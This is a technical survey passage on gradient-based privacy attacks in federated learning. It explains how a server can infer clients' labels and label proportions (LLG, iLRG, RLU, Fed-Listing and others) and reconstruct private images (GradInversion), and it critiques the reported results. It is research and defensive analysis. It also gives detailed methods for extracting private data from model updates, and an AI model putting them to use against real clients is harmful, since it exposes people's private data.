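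The attacker has the bias gradient and often knows $B$, but must guess $\bar p_c$, which depends on the private images. A bad guess is hard to notice because the bias gradient sums to zero, so any guessed probabilities that sum to 1 produce counts that sum to $B$. The batch size also multiplies any error in the guess. To round to the correct count, the attacker must know $\bar p_c$ to within $1/(2B)$, which is 0.125 for a batch of 4 but 0.004 for a batch of 128.

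Labels are easier to count when the model is untrained. Chen and Vikalo (2024), in *Recovering Labels from Local Updates in Federated Learning*, note that an untrained model gives any wrong class a probability close to $1/C$ on average, and that this probability approaches zero as accuracy improves. The methods below were all designed for the gradient of one batch, and they differ mainly in how they estimate this unknown probability or avoid needing it.

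### LLG

Wainakh and colleagues proposed Label Leakage from Gradients (LLG), which uses the weight gradient alone. They add up each row to get one number per class, $r_c$. If every image's features have roughly the same total, $A$, then $r_c$ is the bias gradient multiplied by $A$:

$$r_c \approx A\left(\bar p_c - \frac{n_c}{B}\right) = m\,n_c + o_c$$

Here $m = -A/B$ is the "impact", the amount by which one more image of a class lowers that class's row sum. The "offset" $o_c = A\bar p_c$ is the row sum the class would have if the batch contained no images of it. An attacker who knows both can work out the count.

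LLG builds up a list of labels in three steps:

1. Add every class with a negative row sum to the list. For each one, subtract $m$ from its row sum, which raises it, because $m$ is negative.
2. Subtract the estimated offset from every row sum.
3. Add the class with the smallest row sum to the list, subtract $m$ from that sum, and repeat until the list has as many labels as there are images.

The labels from the first step are certainly correct if the features are non-negative. The other labels depend on estimates of $m$ and $o_c$, and Wainakh and colleagues consider three attackers who can estimate them in different ways.

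The weakest attacker sees only the gradient. It adds up the negative row sums, divides by the number of images, and multiplies by $1 + 1/C$, a correction chosen empirically. It sets the offsets to zero. The stronger attacker, LLG\*, also has the model and can feed it dummy images that are all black, all white or random. It gets the impact from a dummy batch labelled entirely as one class, and the offsets from the row sums of the other classes, which have a count of zero in that batch. The strongest attacker, LLG+, does the same with real images, using ten batches from each class.

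In the earlier example, the counts depend on the estimate of the impact. Let $A$ be 1, so the row sums are (−0.1, 0.35, −0.25) and the correct impact is −0.25. The first step lists classes 1 and 3 and raises their sums to 0.15 and 0. Even with offsets of zero, the third step then adds class 3 and class 1, which gives the correct counts. But the weakest attacker estimates the impact as $\frac{-0.35}{4} \times \frac{4}{3}$, or −0.117. Class 3 then still has the smallest sum after its second listing, so it gets a third, and the counts are (1, 0, 3). The estimate is too small in magnitude because the predicted probabilities cancel much of the negative total. With 100 classes, each probability is about 0.01 and cancels very little.

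The experiments show the same pattern. Wainakh and colleagues ran each experiment 100 times, using a small convolutional network with sigmoid activations and random weights, and batches of 1 to 128 images. They mostly reported results for unbalanced batches, in which half the images came from one class and a quarter from another. These are a better test than large balanced batches, where an attacker who guesses equal counts is right much of the time. The weakest attacker recovered over 96% of labels on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, but only about 75% on CelebA, a set of face photographs that they sorted into five hair colours. LLG+ stayed above 98% on both datasets, on MNIST, and on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers.

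The results for LLG\* slightly overstate what a real attacker could achieve, because Wainakh and colleagues chose the kind of dummy image that gave the best results on each dataset. An attacker without labelled data couldn't make that comparison. Even so, LLG\* did notably worse than LLG+ on CIFAR-100.

LLG+ also recovered nearly all labels from LeNet, but on a 20-layer ResNet its accuracy began to fall once batches had more than two images. Wainakh and colleagues attribute this to the network's residual connections, which control the range of the gradients. Batch normalisation may also contribute. In training mode, it uses different statistics for a single-class batch than for a mixed private batch, so the features and probabilities measured on one may not apply to the other.

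LLG is far faster than searching for labels by gradient matching. For the MNIST experiments, the weakest attacker needed 54 seconds in total and LLG+ needed 14.6 minutes, while Zhu and colleagues' joint search for images and labels took 17.4 hours.

### Geng and colleagues' direct estimate

Geng and colleagues start from the same approximation but solve it for each class in one step:

$$n_c \approx B\left(\bar p_c - \frac{r_c}{A}\right)$$

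The attacker feeds dummy data into the network to estimate both $\bar p_c$ and the average feature total $A$, then calculates the counts, so the attack has no list to fill and needs no labelled data. It assumes that dummy images produce similar average predictions to the private ones and that the feature total varies little from image to image. Neither assumption is likely to hold exactly, but both are reasonable for an untrained network, which hardly distinguishes one image from another.

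The attack was tested on LeNet networks with images from CIFAR-10 and from 200 ImageNet classes. In the ImageNet batches of 16 where one class appeared seven times, it recovered 99.19% of labels, against 62.30% for GradInversion's rule. A second test varied the batch size, with every class in the batch appearing twice. On ImageNet, accuracy was 99.00% for batches of 4, 98.44% for 64, 94.20% for 128 (the lowest) and 96.35% for 256.

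Their other large-batch results are harder to trust. The figures for classes that appear four times are identical for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet at all seven batch sizes, which looks like a copying error. The CIFAR-10 figures for larger batches also can't match the design they describe, because a batch of 256 in which every class appears twice needs 128 classes and CIFAR-10 has ten.

This method and LLG use the feature total $A$ only because they work from the weight gradient. If the last layer has a bias, the attacker can read $\bar p_c - n_c/B$ directly from the bias gradient, and then needs only $\bar p_c$ to find the label count $n_c$.

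### Using the rank of the gradient

*Revealing and Protecting Labels in Distributed Training* (2021) takes a different approach, which needs neither the mean probability nor non-negative features. It treats the last layer's weight gradient as one matrix, with a row for each of the $C$ classes and a column for each of the $d$ features:

$$G = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\left(p^{(i)} - q^{(i)}\right)h^{(i)\top}$$

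Each image contributes a column vector times a row vector, which is a matrix of rank 1. The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions it contains. If the batch is smaller than both $C$ and $d$, and no image's contribution is a combination of the others', then the rank of $G$ equals the number of images, so the attacker doesn't need to know the batch size in advance.

The attacker then uses a singular value decomposition, which splits a matrix into its independent directions, to find the space spanned by the vectors $p^{(i)} - q^{(i)}$. This space contains every linear combination of those vectors, so the attacker can't tell which of its members are the original ones. If class $c$ is in the batch, the space must include a vector whose only negative entry is at $c$, because $p - q$ has this form for an image of that class. For each class, the attacker checks whether such a vector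 exists using linear programming, a method for solving systems of linear constraints.

Suppose a batch for a four-class model contains one image of class 1 and one of class 3, giving the vectors (−0.7, 0.3, 0.2, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.2, −0.7, 0.3). Classes 1 and 3 pass the test because these vectors already have the required signs. Classes 2 and 4 fail. If a weighted sum of the vectors had its only negative entry at class 2 or class 4, its entries for classes 1 and 3 would both have to be non-negative. That is possible only if both weights are zero or negative, and then the remaining entry can't be positive.

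The test shows only whether a class is present. In a model with many more classes, adding a second image of class 1 would raise the rank to 3, but normally the same two classes would pass and no others. The attacker would know that one label was repeated but not which one. The attack also fails when the batch is large compared with the number of classes. Every vector $p - q$ sums to zero, so at most $C - 1$ of them can be independent. In a ten-class problem, nine images are enough to fill the whole space, and every class then passes whether or not it is present. ImageNet has far more classes, so it allows much larger batches.

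The paper compared its attack with GradInversion's rule on two image classifiers, ResNet-50 and EfficientNet-B0. The comparison is useful because ResNet-50 produces only non-negative features, while EfficientNet-B0 uses the Swish activation, which can output small negative numbers. With negative features, the row for a class absent from the batch can have negative entries, so GradInversion's rule is no longer justified. The rank and the linear programme are unaffected because they use only the signs of $p - q$.

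### Solving for all the counts together

The iLRG attack, from *Instance-wise Batch Label Restoration via Gradients in Federated Learning* (2023), returns to counting labels and estimates the unknown probabilities from the gradient. Because the mean prediction $\bar p$ depends on which classes are in the batch, the attack treats finding the counts and $\bar p$ as one problem.

It first estimates a typical feature vector for each class. For a batch, dividing row $c$ of the weight gradient by entry $c$ of the bias gradient gives a weighted mixture of the images' features. Images of class $c$ usually have the largest weights, because their multiplier is $p_c - 1$, which is close to −1 when the model is untrained, while the multiplier for the other images is about $1/C$. The mixture is therefore close to the average features of class $c$ when the batch isn't too large. In an untrained network,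 it can be a fair estimate even for larger batches, because different images have such similar features.

The attacker then runs each class's estimated features through the last layer and softmax. This gives $\pi_{k,c}$, the probability that the model assigns to class $c$ when it sees a typical image of class $k$. The mean prediction is the average of these over the batch, so the counting identity becomes

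$$B\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial b_c} = \sum_{k} n_k\,\pi_{k,c} - n_c$$

There is one such equation for each class, and the counts are the only unknowns. Since the probabilities for each class $k$ sum to 1, adding the equations gives zero on both sides. One equation is therefore redundant, so the system also needs the condition that the counts sum to $B$. iLRG solves the system with the Moore–Penrose pseudoinverse, which gives a least-squares solution even when the equations are redundant or slightly inconsistent.

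In the three-class example, suppose a typical image of class 1 gets probabilities (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and a typical image of class 3 gets (0.3, 0.4, 0.3). Counts of (2, 0, 2) then give $2(0.5) + 2(0.3) - 2 = -0.4$ for class 1, which is four times its bias entry of −0.1. The other two equations give 1.4 and −1.0, which are also four times their bias entries. The solution also gives the mean prediction of (0.4, 0.35, 0.25), so the attacker doesn't have to guess it.

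The paper tested iLRG on four types of classifier and three image datasets. In most cases it identified over 99% of the classes present and over 96% of the label counts. It worked with batches of up to 4,096 images and with activation functions that can output negative values, such as Swish and Leaky ReLU. Supplying the recovered labels to existing gradient inversion attacks raised the PSNR of the reconstructed images by 6 to 7 dB on MNIST and CIFAR-100.

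These percentages can't be used to rank the attacks, because iLRG's score for counts measures something different from the share of labels that Wainakh and colleagues report, and each group used different networks and label distributions. The attacks' assumptions are easier to compare. Chen and Vikalo, who were proposing a rival method, list the main restriction of each attack. GradInversion's rule fails with repeated labels, the rank-based attack finds classes but not counts, LLG and Geng and colleagues' method need non-negative activations, and iLRG performs well only on untrained models. The last restriction is consistent with how iLRG estimates features. Once a model gives an image's correct class a high probability, that image's multiplier $p_c - 1$ shrinks towards zero, and misclassified images can dominate the mixture.

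| Attack | What it recovers | Treatment of the mean prediction | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GradInversion's rule (Yin and colleagues) | Which classes are present | Ignores it and ranks classes by their smallest gradient entry | No repeated labels; non-negative features; known batch size |
| LLG (Wainakh and colleagues) | Counts | Sets it to zero, or measures it with dummy or real images | Non-negative features; similar feature totals; known batch size |
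| Direct estimate (Geng and colleagues) | Counts | Measures it with dummy images | Non-negative features; similar feature totals; known batch size |
| Rank-based attack (*Revealing and Protecting Labels in Distributed Training*) | Number of images and which classes are present | Doesn't need it | Fewer images than classes and than features |
| iLRG (*Instance-wise Batch Label Restoration via Gradients in Federated Learning*) | Counts | Calculates it from estimated features for each class | Images of a class have similar features; model is untrained or nearly so |

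## Does label recovery survive local training and accurate models?

Most of the counting attacks start from the gradient of one batch, and their best results come from untrained networks. Labels are harder to count in real deployments because clients usually train for several steps before they send anything, and the model they receive is often fairly accurate already.

### Why accuracy weakens the signal

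The bias gradient for class $c$ is $\bar p_c - n_c/B$, the gap between the class's mean predicted probability and its share of the batch. Training narrows this gap. For example, if a batch of four images has label counts of (2, 0, 2) and an accurate model gives mean probabilities of (0.49, 0.03, 0.48), the bias gradient is only (−0.01, 0.03, −0.02). An attacker who treats the model as untrained, and so assumes a probability of 1/3 for every class, would estimate counts of about (1.4, 1.2, 1.4). The same assumption would recover the correct counts exactly if the model did predict 1/3 for every class.

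The attacker can't easily make a better guess, because an accurate model's mean probabilities nearly equal the class shares the attacker is trying to find. A perfect model would produce a gradient of zero whatever the labels were. Perifanis and Pavlidis (2026) point out in *Federated Art Chase* that rounding can have this effect in practice, because an image whose true-class probability is rounded to exactly 1 no longer adds a negative entry for its class.

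A single misclassified image can outweigh everything the other images contribute to the average gradient. If the model confidently mistook one of the class 1 images for class 2, that image would add about (−0.25, 0.25, 0), whose nonzero entries are roughly eight times the size of the largest entry in the gradient above.

### What several local steps hide

Under FedAvg, the client's bias changes a little with every batch. If the client uses plain gradient descent on $m$ batches of $B$ images, the total change for class $c$ is

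$$\Delta b_c = \eta\left(\frac{N_c}{B} - \sum_{\tau=1}^{m} \bar p_c^{(\tau)}\right)$$

where $N_c$ is the number of class $c$ labels in all the batches together. To find $N_c$, the attacker needs the mean prediction at every step, and all but the first come from models the server never saw.

Whatever those predictions are, a rise in a class's bias proves that the class is present in the client's data. If the class were absent, its bias could only fall, because predicted probabilities are always positive. This holds however many steps the client took and however accurate the model is. Momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next, doesn't break this rule, but weight decay can, because it pulls every parameter towards zero regardless of the labels. A class can still be present if its bias has fallen.

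Counting labels requires an estimate of the hidden predictions. *Privacy Attack in Federated Learning is Not Easy* (Zhu, Huang and Xie, 2024) describes a method by Dimitrov and colleagues that extends Geng and colleagues' direct estimate to FedAvg. The attacker feeds dummy images through both the model the server sent and the model the client returned, and measures the mean prediction and feature total in each. The attacker then assumes that both quantities changed linearly between the two models, estimates the label counts at each step, and combines them. Chen and Vikalo warn that predictions change non-linearly during training, so such interpolation can be highly inaccurate.

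### How RLU estimates the counts

Chen and Vikalo's attack, Recovering Labels from Local Updates (RLU), measures how often the model is wrong and simulates how that changes during local training. Its central quantity is the "erroneous confidence" $S_{k,c}$, the average probability that the model gives to class $c$ for images whose true class is $k$. For a single batch, the expected change in the bias is

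$$\frac{\Delta b_c}{\eta} = \frac{1}{B}\left(n_c \sum_{k\ne c} S_{c,k} - \sum_{k\ne c} n_k\, S_{k,c}\right)$$

Each image of class $c$ raises the bias of $c$ in proportion to the total probability the model assigns to other classes, and each image of another class lowers it in proportion to the probability the model assigns to $c$. RLU rearranges iLRG's equations to get this relationship, but it measures the probabilities on a small labelled auxiliary dataset, whereas iLRG estimates them from the gradient.

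The server feeds the auxiliary images through the model and records their logits. For each true class, it fits a multivariate normal distribution to the logits, draws random samples from it, applies softmax to each sample and averages the results. It then solves a constrained least-squares problem for the class shares $z_c = n_c/B$:

$$\min_z \|Az - u\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad 0 \le z_c \le 1,\ \ \sum_c z_c = 1$$

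Here $u = \Delta b/\eta$, the diagonal entry $A_{cc}$ is $\sum_{k\ne c} S_{c,k}$, and the off-diagonal entry $A_{ck}$ is $-S_{k,c}$. Multiplying the shares by the batch size and rounding gives the counts.

In the example of the accurate model, suppose auxiliary images of class 1 get average probabilities of (0.95, 0.03, 0.02), those of class 2 get (0.02, 0.96, 0.02), and those of class 3 get (0.03, 0.03, 0.94). The equation for class 1 is

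$$0.05\,z_1 - 0.02\,z_2 - 0.03\,z_3 = 0.01$$

Shares of (0.5, 0, 0.5) satisfy this equation and the other two, so RLU finds the correct counts where the uniform guess failed. But the numbers in the equation are small, so small errors matter. If the auxiliary images of class 3 had given (0.02, 0.03, 0.95), the solution would be (0.43, 0, 0.57). For four images, this still rounds to (2, 0, 2). For 64 images in the same proportions, the counts for classes 1 and 3 would each be wrong by about five, so the attacker would know only the rough proportions.

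With several local steps, the server can measure the erroneous confidence at the start and at the end, but must simulate it in between:

1. Average the start and end values, solve the least-squares problem, and divide the resulting counts by the number of batches. This gives a first guess at the counts in each batch.
2. Calculate how much a batch with those counts would change each bias.
3. Convert the bias changes into logit changes. When the bias of class $c$ changes by $\Delta b_c$, its row of weights changes by about $\Delta b_c\,\bar h$, where $\bar h$ is the average feature vector, so its logit changes by about $\Delta b_c\,\|\bar h\|^2$. Dividing the client's weight change by its bias change gives an estimate of $\bar h$.
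4. Shift the means of the logit distributions by these amounts, recalculate the erroneous confidence, and repeat for each remaining step.
5. Compare the simulated end state with the one measured from the client's returned model. If the simulation gives a class too little confidence, raise its count, and if it gives too much, lower it. Then run the simulation again.

Chen and Vikalo report accurate results after five rounds of adjustment. The simulation is crude because it shifts the logits of every image by the same amount and ignores changes in the earlier layers. Zhu, Huang and Xie object that RLU assumes the client uses the same batch at every step. Their objection slightly overstates the problem, because the simulation needs only the same mix of labels in each batch, though randomly drawn batches don't have exactly the same mix.

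The server must also know the batch size, the number of local steps and the learning rate. For other optimisers, RLU multiplies each step by a known weight. With a momentum of 0.9 and ten steps, the first batch affects the final bias 6.5 times as much as the last.

### RLU's results

Chen and Vikalo divided each dataset unevenly among ten clients and compared RLU with three earlier attacks. Two of them, LLG+ and a version of Geng and colleagues' method, used the same auxiliary data as RLU, with 100 images per class. The results for several "epochs" need care, because the formulas treat an epoch as a single batch, so ten epochs here means ten batches. The table gives the percentage of labels that each attack recovered from untrained networks with ReLU activations, first for one batch and then for ten:

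| Dataset and batch size | LLG+ | Geng and colleagues' method | iLRG | RLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN, 32 | 98.4 / 93.4 | 90.6 / 64.4 | 100 / 99.7 | 100 / 100 |
| CIFAR-10, 64 | 98.1 / 87.5 | 98.2 / 86.6 | 97.9 / 71.7 | 100 / 94.6 |
| CIFAR-100, 256 | 93.2 / 94.8 | 94.3 / 92.9 | 99.2 / 90.2 | 100 / 98.1 |
| Tiny-ImageNet (200 classes), 256 | 93.8 / 92.1 | 66.6 / 72.3 | 99.5 / 93.7 | 100 / 97.6 |

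The CIFAR-10 result for ten batches shows that identifying which classes are present isn't always easier than estimating their proportions. RLU recovered 94.6% of the 640 labels but correctly determined whether a class was present for only 84.5% of the classes, so it got one or two of the ten wrong. A class with only a few images is easy to miss because its count can be smaller than the estimation error.

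RLU's lead is largest when clients have very different data. In a ten-batch test on CIFAR-10 in which each client held only two or three classes, RLU recovered 96.1% of labels, while LLG+ recovered 76.6% and iLRG 44.9%. When the clients' data was more balanced, RLU recovered 93.1%, about one percentage point less than LLG+ and Geng and colleagues' method.

The optimiser also matters. When Chen and Vikalo raised momentum from 0.1 to 0.9 on SVHN, iLRG fell from 81.9% to 11.4%, while RLU fell only from 98.7% to 91.6%. On CIFAR-100, the same change did not affect LLG+, which was less than two points below RLU. They also tested FedProx, a variant of FedAvg that penalises clients for moving far from the server's model. A strong penalty reduced LLG+ from 91.7% to 7.9% on SVHN, but RLU stayed near or above 90% on all three datasets.

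All the attacks got worse as the model improved. With a model at 90% training accuracy and ten local batches, the percentage of labels recovered was:

| Dataset | RLU | iLRG |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 75.6 | 59.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | 83.3 | 66.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | 72.6 | 48.7 |

The paper's text attributes the RLU figures to iLRG. This must be a mistake, because adding RLU's stated lead to those figures would give RLU 100.6% on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100, RLU therefore got about 700 of 2,560 labels wrong. However, it needs little auxiliary data, and using five images per class instead of 100 lowered its accuracy by at most 3.1 percentage points.

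### Classes and counts on a more accurate model

An attacker who knows nothing can sometimes match a 75% recovery rate by guessing. Perifanis and Pavlidis compared recovery with guessing, using a network that was 97.5% accurate on ten classes of hand-drawn sketches. Their clients trained only the last layer and took a single step. This should favour the attacker, but the private sketches were deliberately hard ones, those on which the model had the highest loss.

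In the first test, a client held five sketches, each from a different class, and the model misclassified all of them. The five lowest entries in the bias gradient identified four of the five classes. They missed "line", whose entry was slightly positive because the model had confidently mistaken a triangle for a line, and included "sun", which was absent. Perifanis and Pavlidis then scored all 252 possible sets of five classes, giving extra credit to classes with large rows in the weight gradient. This found the correct set only if the coefficient on the extra credit was between about 0.0008 and 0.019. An attacker who doesn't already know the classes has no obvious way to choose that coefficient.

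In the second test, the attacker tried to count labels from the average of several clients' updates. The attacker used public sketches to calculate a typical gradient for each class, then looked for the mixture of these gradients that best matched the average. This recovered 87.5% of the labels with one client and 75% with five or ten. Guessing equal numbers for every class would have scored 80%.

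With two or more clients, the attack never assigned images to a class that no client held. Perifanis and Pavlidis conclude that it reveals which classes are present more reliably than how often they occur. But a count of zero was weak evidence that a class was absent. In the ten-client test, the attack assigned no images to "sun" or "cloud", which occurred six and eight times. The hard sketches probably made the counts worse. The model classifies most public sketches correctly, so their gradients are very different from those of confident mistakes.

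Zhu, Huang and Xie conclude more broadly that label inference has not worked well when clients train for several epochs with batches of more than about 50 images. RLU's results on untrained networks, with ten batches of 64 or 256 images, are evidence against such a strict limit, although ten batches are far fewer than several passes over a large dataset. Zhu, Huang and Xie reviewed RLU but didn't run it, and they don't report label accuracy for any attack.

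They used Dimitrov and colleagues' interpolation method as the first stage of an image attack. This label-counting step worked at a learning rate of 0.004 but failed with errors at 0.1. It also failed when they divided the data among ten clients, which gave each client about ten times as many images as in their main tests. They blame the poor images on wrong label counts, which is plausible, but they didn't measure how many counts were wrong.

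### Inferring a client's overall label distribution

An attacker may need only the rough label proportions in a client's whole dataset, rather than the labels in any particular update. These proportions could reveal how common a disease is at one hospital, and the server can collect evidence about them over many rounds.

Ma, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Whispers of Data*, infer a client's label proportions from its model's accuracy on each class, since a model usually performs better on classes for which it has seen many examples. The server gathers auxiliary data with the same classes as the client's and uses it to train simulated clients. It first estimates the size of the real client's dataset by adjusting the size of a simulated one until the two produce gradients of similar length. It then creates many simulated clients with known label proportions, records their accuracy on each class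 after every round, and trains a recurrent neural network to predict the proportions from these records. The server tests the real client's uploaded models in the same way and feeds the results to the trained network. Ma and colleagues argue that differential-privacy noise disturbs this attack less than attacks that analyse changes in the last layer. But the server still needs the client's complete model to run its tests, so withholding the last layer's update would hinder the attack.

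The experiments used 900 simulated clients for training and 300 for testing. One measure of error was the L1 distance, the sum of the absolute differences between the true and predicted label proportions. It ranges from 0 for a perfect prediction to 2 for a completely wrong one, and half of it is the share of the data assigned to the wrong class. With strongly unbalanced clients, the attack's error was 0.081 on MNIST and 0.097 on FER2013, a dataset of facial expressions. Decaf, an earlier attack that analyses last-layer changes, had errors of 0.092 and 0.414. Guessing equal proportions on MNIST would have given an error of about 0.9, far higher than the attack's.

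The results are much less impressive for nearly balanced clients. The number of examples in each class varied by at most 10%, so guessing equal proportions would typically give an error of about 0.05. The attack's error was 0.044 on MNIST and 0.063 on AG-News, a set of news articles. Decaf had a lower error on both, although Ma and colleagues describe their own method as superior. The test clients were also simulated, so the results don't show what happens when a real client's data differ from the attacker's auxiliary data.

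*Fed-Listing* (Nakarmi, Son and colleagues, 2026) uses the last layer to attack graph neural networks, which classify items using both their own features and those of linked items, such as papers linked by citations. The attacker sets aside 20% of the original dataset as auxiliary data and uses it to simulate federated training with many different label distributions. The attacker records the changes in each simulated client's last layer over 50 rounds and trains a small neural network to predict the client's label proportions from them. Using all the layers instead usually gave worse results and took up to 479 times longer to train.

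The table gives the L1 distance for clients with a random mix of classes and for clients with only one class:

| Dataset | Mixed: Fed-Listing | Mixed: Decaf | Mixed: random guess | One class: Fed-Listing | One class: Decaf | One class: random guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 0.183 | 0.796 | 0.471 | 1.287 | 1.350 | 1.787 |
| PubMed | 0.093 | 0.812 | 0.582 | 1.196 | 1.000 | 0.940 |
| Citeseer | 0.107 | 0.244 | 0.336 | 1.676 | 1.292 | 1.615 |
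| Amazon Computers | 0.225 | 0.953 | 1.050 | 0.860 | 1.874 | 1.732 |

Fed-Listing is clearly best for mixed clients. It does badly on clients with a single class, and worse than a random guess on PubMed and Citeseer, although Nakarmi and colleagues claim it is particularly strong on such clients. Single-class clients are not necessarily safe, though. If the last layer has a bias, they should be the easiest to identify, because only the bias for their class rises. The scores also vary a lot between experiments. On Amazon Computers clients with one class missing, what appears to be the same attack has an error of 0.617 in one table and 0.120 in another.

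Good auxiliary data matters more for Fed-Listing than for RLU. With artificially generated graphs as auxiliary data, Fed-Listing's error for mixed clients rose to between 0.286 and 0.713. A malicious server can infer labels much more accurately with EC-LDA, which limits the size of the model's weights before the server sends the model to clients. EC-LDA's error was below 0.09 in every test. Smaller weights generally push the predictions closer to uniform, as in an untrained model, which makes the labels easier to count.

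## How do labels and batch statistics lead to high-resolution images?

An attacker who has recovered the labels may know that a batch contains a balloon, a bear and a trolleybus, but not what the photographs look like. Gradient matching alone mostly fails to recover the pixels of a batch of full-size photographs. In 2021, GradInversion produced recognisable photographs of 224 by 224 pixels from the averaged gradient of a 50-layer network by combining gradient matching with recovered labels and the private batch's normalisation statistics. The method for using the statistics came from earlier research on a different problem.

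### Why means and variances constrain an image

Each channel of a convolutional network responds to some visual pattern, such as an edge at a particular angle in an early layer or a patch of fur in a later one. The channel's mean over a batch measures how strongly the pattern appears overall. Its variance measures how much the response varies within and between images.

Suppose a channel detects vertical edges and has eight activations across a tiny private batch: (0, 4, 0, 0, 0, 0, 4, 0). The mean is 1 and the variance is 3. A blurred trial batch might produce a weak response of 1 at every position, which gives the same mean but a variance of 0. An attacker who knows the private statistics can therefore tell that the trial images lack sharp edges, which a total variation penalty would not reveal.

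Many different batches share the same mean and variance, because the strong responses could be at any of 28 pairs of positions. One channel's statistics therefore constrain what the batch contains, but not where it appears or in which image. Deeper layers narrow this down somewhat, because their patterns are arrangements of simpler ones. For example, a channel that detects a dog's face responds only when the eyes and nose are in roughly the right places.

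Even the batch statistics from all the channels together can't determine the images. ResNet-50 normalises 26,560 channels, so its batch statistics amount to 53,120 numbers, about a third as many as the pixel values in one full-size photograph. They still make the search easier, because every normalisation layer provides targets to match and the attacker can compute how each pixel affects them with ordinary backpropagation, whereas gradient matching needs second derivatives.

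### DeepInversion

*Dreaming to Distill* (Yin, Molchanov and colleagues, 2019) introduces DeepInversion, a method for training a new network to copy an old one without the old network's training images. It creates substitute images from the trained network alone. DeepInversion extends DeepDream, an earlier technique that starts from random noise and adjusts the pixels until the network assigns the image to a chosen class. DeepDream also penalises total variation and large pixel values, but it doesn't constrain the layers between the pixels and the class scores. DeepDream's images look unnatural, even when the network classifies them confidently.

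DeepInversion adds a penalty on those intermediate layers:

$$\mathcal{R}_{\mathrm{BN}}(x') = \sum_l \left\|\mu_l(x') - \mu_l^{\mathrm{ref}}\right\|_2 + \sum_l \left\|\sigma_l^2(x') - \sigma_l^{2,\mathrm{ref}}\right\|_2$$

Here $\mu_l(x')$ and $\sigma_l^2(x')$ are the means and variances that the trial batch $x'$ produces in layer $l$, with one entry per channel, and the reference values are their targets. If a layer had only the edge-detecting channel from the example, the blurred batch's penalty would be 0 for its mean and 3 for its variance. DeepInversion takes its reference values from the network's stored running statistics, which approximate averages over the whole training set.

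On CIFAR-10, Yin and colleagues added the components one at a time and used the resulting images to train a new network, the "student". They then measured the student's accuracy on real photographs:

| Images used for training | VGG-11 copied to VGG-11 | VGG-11 copied to ResNet-18 | ResNet-34 copied to ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class target only | 13.55% | 13.45% | 13.61% |
| With pixel penalties (DeepDream) | 36.59% | 39.67% | 29.98% |
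| With statistics penalty as well (DeepInversion) | 84.16% | 83.82% | 91.43% |

The statistics penalty raised accuracy by 44 to 61 percentage points. Since nothing else changed between the last two rows, this is good evidence that matching the statistics makes synthetic images more like the training data.

DeepInversion also produced full-size images, 224 by 224 pixels, from a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. The objects appeared in plausible settings, such as clouds around a balloon and water around a catamaran. Other networks usually assigned the images to the intended class. VGG-11, for example, did so for 80.1% of them, compared with 6.7% of DeepDream's.

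These images look like typical members of their classes rather than copies of training photographs, because the stored statistics describe what more than a million photographs have in common. Yin and colleagues noted that their images often had similar colours and backgrounds, with plain green for grass and plain blue for the sea. An attacker in federated learning needs information about one client's batch to recover the particular images in it.

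### How GradInversion searches for the images

GradInversion, from a largely overlapping team, obtains this information from the client's gradient and, in its strongest version, from the private batch's own statistics. Its objective adds up several terms:

$$\min_{x'} \; \alpha_G \sum_l \left\|\nabla_{W_l}\mathcal{L}(x',\hat y) - g_l\right\|_2 + \alpha_{\mathrm{TV}}\,\mathrm{TV}(x') + \alpha_2\|x'\|_2 + \alpha_{\mathrm{BN}}\,\mathcal{R}_{\mathrm{BN}}(x') + \alpha_{\mathrm{group}}\left\|x' - \bar x\right\|_2$$

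In every layer, the first term compares the client's gradient $g_l$ with the trial batch's gradient, which is computed using the recovered labels $\hat y$. The next two terms discourage noise and extreme pixel values. The fourth is DeepInversion's penalty, and the last pulls each attempt towards a consensus image $\bar x$. The weights $\alpha$ balance the terms.

The attacker first recovers the labels from the last layer's gradients and assigns one to each trial image. This avoids the ambiguity over order that can stall a joint search.

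Yin and colleagues found that Euclidean distance worked better than cosine distance for the gradient term. It even led to a lower final cosine distance (0.110 against 0.139). Geiping and colleagues had found the opposite on a trained ResNet-18, so the best choice seems to depend on the rest of the attack.

Searches that start from different random noise tend to put the same object in slightly different places, because a convolutional network responds in much the same way when an object moves slightly. To correct for this, GradInversion runs eight searches at once and combines their candidates for each image into a consensus image. It averages the eight candidates, aligns each one to that average with image-registration software, and then averages the aligned versions. The attack starts doing this after 5,000 iterations and recalculates the consensus image every 100 iterations. It also adds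 a little random noise to the pixels at each update so that the searches keep exploring. A full run takes 20,000 iterations.

### Results on ImageNet photographs

Yin and colleagues compared GradInversion with other methods on batches of eight ImageNet photographs, using gradients from a trained ResNet-50. They aligned each reconstruction with the original before calculating PSNR, so small shifts in position did not count as errors.

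| Method | Labels | PSNR (dB) | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise (starting point) | – | 9.96 | 1.351 |
| Joint search (Zhu and colleagues) | Searched with the images | 10.25 | 1.319 |
| Cosine matching with total variation (Geiping and colleagues) | Given | 11.70 | 0.749 |
| DeepInversion, no client gradient | Given | 10.13 | 0.728 |
| Image generator (BigGAN) fitted to the gradient | Given | 10.15 | 0.722 |
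| GradInversion, network's stored statistics | Recovered | 11.24 | 0.633 |
| GradInversion, exact batch statistics | Recovered | 12.93 | 0.484 |

DeepInversion's images show the right classes but have little visible connection to the private photographs, and their LPIPS is 0.728. GradInversion with stored statistics improves on this score by 0.095, and using exact batch statistics improves it by a further 0.149. The two versions of GradInversion differ only in their reference values, so the difference between their scores is the experiment's best evidence that the private batch's statistics are valuable.

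The images are still far from exact copies. A PSNR of 12.9 dB means a typical pixel is off by about 23% of the full range, compared with 32% for the initial noise. The printed reconstructions are much more convincing than one would expect from this error, because the main objects have recognisable shapes and textures even where the colours are wrong.

It is also generous to assume that the attacker has the exact batch statistics. Yin and colleagues justified this by pointing to synchronised batch normalisation, in which machines training one model together pool their batch statistics. A federated client might not share its statistics at all.

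### Larger batches and vulnerable images

The reconstructions became less detailed as the batch grew. The largest batch had 48 images, the most the attack could handle on a graphics processor with 32 GB of memory. To measure how much the reconstructions still revealed, Yin and colleagues searched the dataset for the original photograph most similar to each one, comparing the features that the network computed instead of the raw pixels. For batches of 48, the closest photograph was the private one about 28% of the time.

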